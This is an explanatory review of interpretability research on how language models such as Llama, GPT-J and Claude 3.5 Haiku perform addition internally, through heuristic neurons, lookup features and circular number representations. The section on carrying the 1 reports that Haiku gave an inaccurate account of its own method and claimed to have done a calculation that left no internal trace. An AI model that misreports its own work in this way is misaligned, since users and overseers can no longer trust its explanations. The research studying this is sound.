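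The neurons' labels varied more across formats than their importance did. Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons in each format with the same method and threshold. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same families of rules in all three formats. Agreement was highest for addition, at 53.9%, and lowest for multiplication, at 20.1%. Both are far above chance, which would give about 5% and 2%. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can belong to several families. A looser measure of overlap between pairs of formats averaged 0.75 out of 1.

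The method labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition (76%) and 424 of the 768 for division (55%), compared with 91% in the original study. For addition, rules about the result were much more common than rules about the inputs. Digit patterns were the most common, followed by remainders and then ranges.

### Getting the numbers to the neurons

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that a circuit for sums written in symbols is useless for word problems and code. This looks like the opposite result, but they studied the earlier stage, in which attention brings the numbers to the last token.

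One study tried to find how little information Llama-3-8B must pass between tokens to do arithmetic. For the first 15 layers, the researchers replaced the vector at each token with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. Each token could then carry information about itself and the kind of task, but not about the other numbers. In the next two layers, the last token could read from all the others. After that, the rest of the calculation had to happen at the last token, without further input from the others. This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the intact model got right, and 85% of the two-number sums.

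Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in those two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy on sums of three numbers. Two of the heads that mattered most were the ones that Nikankin and colleagues had identified as carrying the first and second number.

On prompts such as "The sum of 12 and 30 is", the stripped-down model also solved every sum that the intact model had solved. But it solved only 0.5% of the intact model's correct additions when they were written as a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% when they were written as a short Python program. The intact model solved more than 99% of the additions in both formats.

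The two studies intervene in different parts of the network, so their results are compatible. Naganna and colleagues examined only the late neurons, while Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the early layers, where the model may have to work out from a story which numbers belong together and whether to add or subtract them. Different formats plausibly need different early processing but then use many of the same late neurons. This would also explain why copying those neurons' activations corrects so many failures. No experiment has yet followed one word problem through both stages.

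### Number words and other languages

Arithmetic is harder for models when the numbers are written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in number words. The median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian.

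For each format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They measured each set's overlap with the set for digits by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. The digit set shares about a quarter of its neurons with the English set and about one in eight with the Italian set. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only 0.005.

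These values are lower than a shared circuit would suggest, for two good reasons. First, Naganna and colleagues selected problems the model solves, whereas de Varda and colleagues also included the many it gets wrong. Second, the two groups measured importance differently. De Varda and colleagues compared 44 + 22 with 44 − 22 and looked for neurons that make the model prefer one answer to the other. This could favour neurons that react to the operator over those that react to the size or digits of the result.

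In this study, models whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more also did better on problems written in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. On individual problems, models almost always answered wrong when a problem in words barely engaged the neurons for digits. They were right more often when it engaged those neurons strongly, but still often failed. De Varda and colleagues say they can't infer which computation the shared neurons perform, so their results support a reused circuit but don't show that it is a bag of heuristics.

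Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found much closer agreement between digits and words. They studied five models on expressions such as 2 × 12 + 3 and defined a circuit as the 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that matter most for a task. They then kept one task's circuit intact while the model did another task, and gave all other connections their values from a different prompt. When Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B did sums in words, the circuit for those sums preserved 57% of its preference for the right answer, and the circuit for sums in digits preserved 53%.

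Their expressions were easier than those of de Varda and colleagues, and Qwen3-8B solved 77% of the ones written in words. The circuits may match so well because the models in this study mostly succeeded with number words. They also compared connections between whole layers and heads, so two tasks could share those connections and still rely on different neurons.

Similar inputs weren't enough to produce similar circuits. When Qwen3-8B had to spell out an expression in words without calculating it, the circuit for sums preserved only 40% of the model's preference for the right output, while the circuit found on the spelling task preserved 98%. The gap was smaller in the other direction. On sums in digits, the spelling circuit preserved 48% and the circuit for sums preserved 60%. Kisako and colleagues suspect that their fixed cut-off gave the spelling circuit more connections than it needs,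 and a smaller version of the circuit transferred less well. Reuse also extends beyond written sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests 28 addition neurons from Llama-3.1-8B on hours, months and weekdays.

Expressions with three numbers also hint at whether models calculate step by step. A person who calculates 6 + 2 × 5 first decides to multiply 2 by 5. Kisako and colleagues asked models only to name that first step. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task preserved just 24% of the model's preference for the right answer on actual calculations. They suggest that the model may process several terms at once, perhaps with a bag of heuristics, instead of parsing the expression step by step. The stripped-down model of Mamidanna and colleagues also suggests this for plain sums, because it could add three numbers even though no token before the last could store the sum of the first two. But the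 last token still had 15 layers in which to add the numbers one after another, so neither result rules out a step-by-step calculation at that token.

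## Estimating the size and fixing the last digit at the same time

Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that fire when a result lies in a certain range, but they couldn't explain how the network works out that range. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. They found one group of features that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit exactly. The two groups work in parallel, and the network combines their results near the end.

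### Tracing a single sum

Ameisen and colleagues replace Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder that is easier to interpret, since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder was trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs while using few features at once. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

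For each prompt they study, the researchers keep the attention patterns that Haiku itself produced and add a correction wherever the substitute's output is off. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same logits as Haiku on that prompt. The direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is then easy to calculate:

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The sum of all such influences on a feature, including those from the input tokens and the corrections, determines whether it becomes active. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the influences as arrows, running from the input to the possible answers. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained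 by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

For addition, the researchers could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. In these operand plots, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 appears as a lattice of 200 points. The researchers also used the plots to find mistakes in their earlier interpretations. From examples of ordinary text alone, they had taken this "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

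### Two routes to 95

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, the approximate route starts with features for "add something near 57". These feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The labels are rough names for features that respond to a range of numbers, so they don't match exact arithmetic, where 36 + 60 is 96. The 92 is best understood as the middle of a range that includes 95.

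The exact route starts with features for a number that ends in 9. They feed "add something that ends in 9", which feeds "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digits, and that feeds "the sum ends in 5". Only 95 fits both "near 92" and "ends in 5", and features for sums ending in 95 become active where the routes meet. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a medium-precision route that helps narrow the estimate.

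They call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in a table of single-digit sums. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature received separate contributions u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and fired when h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) was positive. Then

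h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire for 6 + 8 = 14 or 7 + 9 = 16, so it can't stand for "ends in 5". The network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining all the pairs that give a 5. Ameisen and colleagues found connections of this kind: features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others.

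### How precise the estimate has to be

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If an estimate narrows the sum to ten or fewer consecutive numbers, knowing the last digit leaves at most one candidate. With eleven numbers, there can be two, such as 85 and 95 in the range from 85 to 95. If the network picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit, it is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 gives 95, an estimate of 90 leaves a tie between 85 and 95, and an estimate of 89 gives 85.

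Rounding 36 and 59 to the nearest ten isn't precise enough to pick out the right sum ending in 5, because it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is exactly halfway between 95 and 105. The tens digits alone place the sum between 80 and 98, which leaves 85 and 95. The column method uses a carry to decide between them. An estimate can decide without a carry if it reflects that 36 and 59 are both in the upper half of their tens. If the network estimates each number to within 2, its estimate of the sum is within 4, which is always precise enough to identify the sum once the last digit is known.

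Real features shift logits gradually, so the sharpness of the estimate matters as well as its centre. Suppose that the size features lower the logit of each candidate n by (n − m)² / 2s², where m is the centre of the estimate and s its spread, and that the last-digit features have ruled out every number with a different ending. If the centre is off by d, with d no greater than 5, the closest rival is ten away from the correct answer and 10 − d from the centre. The log-odds of the correct answer against that rival are

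[(10 − d)² − d²] / 2s² = 10(5 − d) / s²

If the estimate is centred on 92, the nearer candidate is 95, so the distance d is 3. With a spread of 2, the odds of 95 against 85 are about 148 to 1, but with a spread of 5 they are only 2.2 to 1. If d is 5, the estimate is centred midway between the two candidates, so they are equally likely whatever the spread.

Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise features in a small 18-layer research model. That model got 98.6% of the addition prompts right, while Haiku got all of them right. The researchers suggest the lower precision may explain the difference.

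### Disrupting one route at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself, usually by setting a group of features to the negative of its original value. This counteracts the group's normal effect instead of removing it.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the final 9 in 59 gave 91, when by the same logic (6 + 6 = 12) it should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore caution against reading too much into the exact digits. More importantly, both wrong answers stayed in the nineties.

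Suppressing the approximate features for the two inputs weakened the size estimate but left the last-digit route alone. When the researchers instead suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, Haiku spread its probability over a range of about five numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the remaining size information seems precise enough to determine this sum once the last digit is known. The width of the range is only a rough guide to that precision, though, because using a negative setting to suppress the features also pushes the network away from the correct digit.

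### Sums that nobody wrote as sums

The "_6 + _9" feature also responds to text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was also active in a business table in which a cost of $26,880 rose by about $9,000 to $35,820.

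The feature was also common in academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model must next predict the year, 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the last digits to add are again 9 and 6. In the graph for this citation, five features from ordinary addition problems combine with two groups of features about the journal. The groups represent journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year that ends in 0, so the founding year is also split into an approximate size and an exact last digit.

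Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. We wouldn't expect the year to change this way if the model had memorized the citation as a whole. The lookup feature affected the output mainly through the features for the sum, as expected from the graph. The researchers don't know how Haiku detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

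The result of a lookup can be an intermediate step in a longer calculation. Haiku correctly continued a line of Python code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the "4 + 5" features raise the logit of 9, which would be the right answer if the expression ended there. They also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and features that recognize the type of expression favour this second use. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku may reuse its lookup features this way more generally, but this example is a single graph.

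### What the tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts but not how widely. They also chose examples where the method worked well. The same papers apply the method to tasks such as answering medical questions and inventing acronyms. Addition is easier to check than most of these because the researchers can test every pair of two-digit numbers.

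The method takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so the graph shows information about 36 and 59 arriving at the equals sign, but not why the attention heads moved it there. The corrections feed into other features, but the graph can't show where the corrections come from. It also omits any feature that matters because another feature has switched it off.

The interventions confirm less than they seem to. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method almost guarantees some results, because it calculates a direct connection between two features from the same fixed weights that carry the effect in the experiment. The informative results are those further along, especially changes in the answer itself. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for their interventions and typically reported the one with the largest effect. In the 18-layer model, they applied the same disturbance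 to the substitute and the original. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of up to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew over the following layers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* provides an outside check. The interpretability company built its own cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the same task in 2023 and found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

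The transcoder found relevant features without guidance on what to look for. Some promoted large numbers, some promoted multiples of 5, and some promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd. But the result was messier than the earlier account. One of the strongest features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another worked only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. Goodfire compares these narrow features to special-case lookups. It chose all the features using one prompt, which may have favoured features specific to that prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture.

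An apparent lookup table for addition could partly be a product of the method used to find it. In a review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not the geometry in which the network stores it. If the network represents last digits as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation, the transcoder might break that one operation into many separate entries such as "_6 + _9". Work by Zhou and colleagues on the frequencies in number representations makes this a serious possibility. The review also compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program, because the graph shows how the model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

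Ameisen and colleagues partly made up for this by examining the connections among all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. Most of these connections made sense and followed the same general pattern as the graph for 36 + 59. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond one sum, but it comes from the transcoder rather than the original model. The evidence that Haiku controls size and last digit separately is stronger, because the researchers could change one without the other in the original model.

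### Why Claude says it carried the 1

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, so it couldn't write out any steps. It answered 95 and then claimed to have carried the 1. They also traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, and the graph showed the same features, estimate and lookup as before.

The mismatch is strong evidence that we can't learn how a model did a sum just by asking it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* attributes the mismatch to Haiku having learned to explain sums in a different way from how it learned to do them. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

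The trace also doesn't show that Haiku was trying to deceive anyone, or that it can't use the column method when it has room to write out the steps. The trace captures only part of the computation, so we can't rule out that some features Haiku uses represent a carry. Even if some do, Haiku's explanation is inaccurate because it leaves out the size estimate.

A model's written reasoning can still match its internal computation, though this can vary from one problem to the next. When Haiku worked through a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no evidence of one.

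### A heuristic or a method?

If the last digit is always right and the estimate is always off by less than 5, the two routes together fully solve two-digit addition, even though neither involves a carry and one is only approximate. Similarly, someone who knows that a bill is about 92 dollars and ends in a 5 can conclude that it's 95.

Ameisen and colleagues describe what they found in Haiku as a set of heuristics because almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. They call it a "graph of heuristics", as distinct from the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described, because the computation has an order. Features for the inputs feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum, though this order doesn't by itself guarantee a right answer.

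Haiku's perfect score on the addition prompts is consistent with a full solution, but it doesn't prove that these two routes are enough. A direct test would keep only the features in the two routes, then check all 10,000 sums and the estimate's error on each. Until someone runs this test, "a method that is correct within its range" is a reasonable but unproven interpretation of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

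The method would be hard to extend to longer numbers, because the estimate must be off by less than 5 however large the sum is. That is about 2% of the largest sum for two-digit numbers, which is 198, but about 0.2% for three-digit numbers and about 0.0002% for six-digit numbers. If the network looked up the last two digits together, the estimate could be off by as much as 49, but a full table would need 10,000 entries instead of 100. The column method can add numbers of any length with the same 100 entries, as long as it can pass a carry from one column to the next.

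## Adding numbers by their remainders

The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work like entries in a table of single-digit sums. A network could also find the last digit by rotation. On a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, adding 9 to 6 means turning the pointer nine marks forward from 6. The pointer passes 9, returns to 0 and stops at 5, the last digit of 15. Researchers have found that several open models represent numbers as positions on circles of this kind.

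### Positions on circles

On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, so its position is

( cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) )

On a circle with period T, numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position, so the position gives the remainder after division by T. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 2 gives whether the number is even or odd. A circle with period 100 has a separate position for every number from 0 to 99, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly noisy position gives only a rough size. The coordinates on these circles are called Fourier features, and longer periods correspond to lower frequencies.

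To add two numbers, a network can add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59 = 95, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

None of these steps carries a 1. But the network stores coordinates, not angles, so it needs the angle-addition formulas. With α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T, they are

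cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Both formulas multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A network can't compute such a product by adding separate contributions from the two numbers, for the same reason that a single feature for "ends in 5" needs the digit pairs. The multiplication has to happen in a nonlinear part of the network, such as an MLP.

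Turning the result into logits is easier. Suppose the sum is s and the circle with period T has the weight w(T). Then the network can give each candidate n the logit

z(n) = Σ w(T) cos(2π(n − s)/T), summed over the periods T

The cosine of a difference of angles expands into cos·cos + sin·sin, so the output step needs only fixed weights on the coordinates of s. Each circle favours the candidates that share its remainder, or come close to it, and the correct answer gets the maximum from all of them. If every weight is 1, its lead over a wrong answer is:

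| Wrong answer is off by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parity contributes most to separating the answer from the numbers closest to it. Only the circle with the longest period separates the answer from numbers ten away, so it needs a larger weight than the others. None of these circles separates 14 from 114, so distinguishing them requires some further information about size.

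### Coarse size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it solved 99.7% of the sums held back for testing.

They then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves across the possible answers. The most prominent short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, while most MLP layers gave more weight to numbers near 108. The five largest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108 as the answer.

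To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long ones, with periods above about 10, or the short ones. The accuracy afterwards was:

| Filter applied to | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Haiku when they disrupted one route at a time.

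Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute its remainders. The table supports the point about size better than the point about remainders. Removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs supply remainders too. The filter may also remove the remainders of the two inputs, which the MLPs need and receive from attention.

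The circles came from ordinary text, not from the addition exercises. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no preference for particular short periods, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54%, but it got 100% in all five runs when it used fixed number vectors from a model already trained on text.

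The number vectors of other pre-trained models had similar periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* lists several later studies that found base-10 periods, including one by Fu and colleagues (2026) on how different language models come to represent numbers in similar ways.

The sum's approximate size also seems to become readable before its exact value. Between layers 20 and 30 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, the logit lens often showed a number within 10 of the answer but rarely the exact answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports a similar order in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model. A reasonable approximation appeared at layer 28, and for larger sums the correct number emerged around layers 35 to 40. The remainders could still exist in earlier layers in a form that the logit lens doesn't decode.

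### The helix and the Clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without training them further. With a short instruction before each problem, the models solved 81%, 77% and 98%, respectively, of all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They described the vector for each number a as

helix(a) = C [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

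where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is a straight line that grows with the number, and the other eight are positions on four circles. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral like the thread of a screw, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the complete original vector and 6.1 for a standard nine-dimensional compression that assumes no particular shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

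The helix explained other tasks less well. It did worse than the standard compression on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the number vectors probably hold further structure that these tasks need.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J gets from the two numbers to their sum:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
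2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

They call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers trained to do modular addition. The neurons' inputs support this account, since they vary mostly with the separate positions of a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mostly with the position of the sum from layer 19 onwards.

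Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs carry out the second step with the angle-addition formulas, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They show the input positions and the output position, but several kinds of computation could connect them. Some small transformers, for example, also add on circles but use a different procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use additional methods.

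They also suggest why a model would use circles instead of adding along a line. A straight line fitted the number vectors in GPT-J almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But when they used positions on that line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Adding along a line requires placing the sum to within half a unit, whereas an estimate to within 5 is enough when the short circles give exact remainders.

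### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve at the word "August" and could have moved six places around that circle without adding any numbers.

The experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* rule that out for most of the questions tested. The researchers searched the residual stream at the last token for small sets of directions that each control one quantity. They trained each set so that swapping its values between two prompts changes only that quantity. For example, replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should change the answer to December.

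Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps controlled the starting month in 93% of tests and the number of months to add in 98%. Just after the MLP, control over the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swaps using a set of directions for the answer worked 85% of the time. Some part of that MLP evidently combines the two inputs. The researchers found the same change at the same point for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

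They then swapped values between tasks. When they copied the answer's values from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually said February. In the opposite direction, copying values from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition made the model answer 14. Over 60% of these swaps produced the expected sum, and none produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the model gave different numbers for them after the swap, so it had not yet reduced the sums to months.

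Some swaps gave 114 where the researchers expected 14, and the researchers counted these as successes. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place for months because it never needs to. The logit formula above also gives 14 and 114 the same value.

A circle of twelve for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum. The model often fails when converting the sum to a month. With January counted as 1, it answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swaps into an addition still revealed the right sum, here 30, in 63% of cases.

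### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has over 14,000 neurons. The researchers found 28 whose value vectors point mostly in the directions that hold the answer to an addition. These 28 include all the neurons that met the same criterion for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that met it for hours.

They tested the 28 in three ways. They set them to zero, they reversed their signs, and they kept only them while setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero. The rest of the network stayed intact in all three tests. Accuracy changed as follows, with offsets of up to one full cycle for the calendar and clock tasks:

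| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition. They can't add on their own, because they depend on earlier layers to deliver the inputs and on later layers to produce the answer. Without them, the model still has 24% accuracy on addition, far above the 0.5% expected by chance, so other components can partly compensate for their loss.

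The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The activation of a neuron in the period-5 group repeats whenever the sum grows by 5. Its value vector acts as an arrow in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the activation stretches, shrinks or reverses that arrow. The network adds up the group's arrows, and the total points roughly to the sum's remainder after division by 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each indicate the position of 22 on their own circle.

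Part of the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find may happen in Llama's gated neurons. Each of these neurons takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mostly from the starting hour and the other mostly from the offset. One reading of neuron 8887 responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The product depends on both the hour and the offset, as the angle formulas require. In ordinary additions, both readings mix the two inputs, so the match with the formulas is less clear.

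Only two neurons make up the period-2 group. Neuron 10297 responds to odd sums and neuron 1712 to even ones, and they push the output in opposite directions. When the researchers set these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. The logit formula predicts this pattern. Without the period-2 circle, the correct answer's logit lead over a candidate one away falls from 2.88 to 0.88 (odds of 18 to 1 become 2.4 to 1), while its lead over a candidate two away doesn't change.

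The most direct evidence of candidate narrowing in Llama's arithmetic is that removing a single clue brought back the candidates that the clue counts against. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which could come from any kind of damage. However, the researchers show the shift in a plot for the months task and don't quantify it.

### How far the evidence reaches

Steering experiments support the role of the circles but suggest that they're not the whole mechanism. The researchers trained probes to read each circle on additions, then used the probes to insert the positions for a different sum. With the target set to 6, a question about months should get the answer June. The average output followed the target on all four tasks, but only when the researchers made the inserted positions ten times as large as the model's own. Results for single questions were much noisier. Steering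 worked well for "Seven months after January" and mostly failed for "Three months after January".

*Algorithms in a real LLM* reports an independent reproduction. Steering produced the intended answer for 60% of additions (4% by chance), 65% of the months and 55% of the weekdays.

The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye, and when they kept only those 28, most of the resulting errors were in sums of two large numbers. This suggests they missed neurons with long periods. The weekdays also fit poorly with any simple numbering. Swaps worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, but steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February.

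Sharper circles are associated with more accurate answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions about months, with sums of up to 96. The model answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small add-on to the model's weights using questions with sums of up to 24. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9% and made the base-10 circles at layer 18 more regular, while circles with other periods barely changed.

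In another version, Todd and colleagues trained the model only to move its representations of the starting month and the offset closer to ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, which suggests that the circles are connected to the computation and are not just a by-product.

But when they copied the sharpened positions into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied randomly chosen directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something else too. The original model often computes the right sum and then names the wrong month, so the training may also have improved the conversion of sums into months, but this experiment isn't enough to tell.

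### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark present the Clock as a definite algorithm. They contrast it with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, where many separate rules deal with ranges, remainders and digits. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a post about the months experiments, describes the 28 neurons as part of a "general-purpose addition module".

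Some of this disagreement is about vocabulary. A rule about the last digit is itself a sum of waves. For example,

(1/10) Σ cos(2πk(n − 5)/10), summed over k = 0 to 9

equals 1 if n ends in 5 and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from a constant, it contains waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A set of rules for the ten last digits can therefore produce exactly the same logits as a few circles, and a rule for a range corresponds to a mixture dominated by longer waves. One could describe a neuron that fires when the sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 as a remainder heuristic or as part of a period-5 circle.

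The two descriptions may also apply to different stages. The range neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe in most detail are in layers 24 and 31, well after the layer in which Llama-3.1-8B computes its sums. A network could add on circles in the middle layers, then use neurons for ranges and digit patterns to convert the positions into a particular number. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the Llama neurons in the earlier study look different from those they found in GPT-J, as one would expect if Llama does this conversion differently. Checking this would require labeling the same neurons by both methods, layer by layer, and seeing which labels better predict the effect of removing them.

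The descriptions differ mainly in what they predict for unseen inputs. If a network learned each rule separately, a rule for results from 150 to 180 would not help with results near 200, and the network's accuracy should depend on how well its rules cover each range. If it adds by rotation, the same neurons should work for any inputs that earlier layers place correctly on the circles, including inputs that aren't written as numbers.

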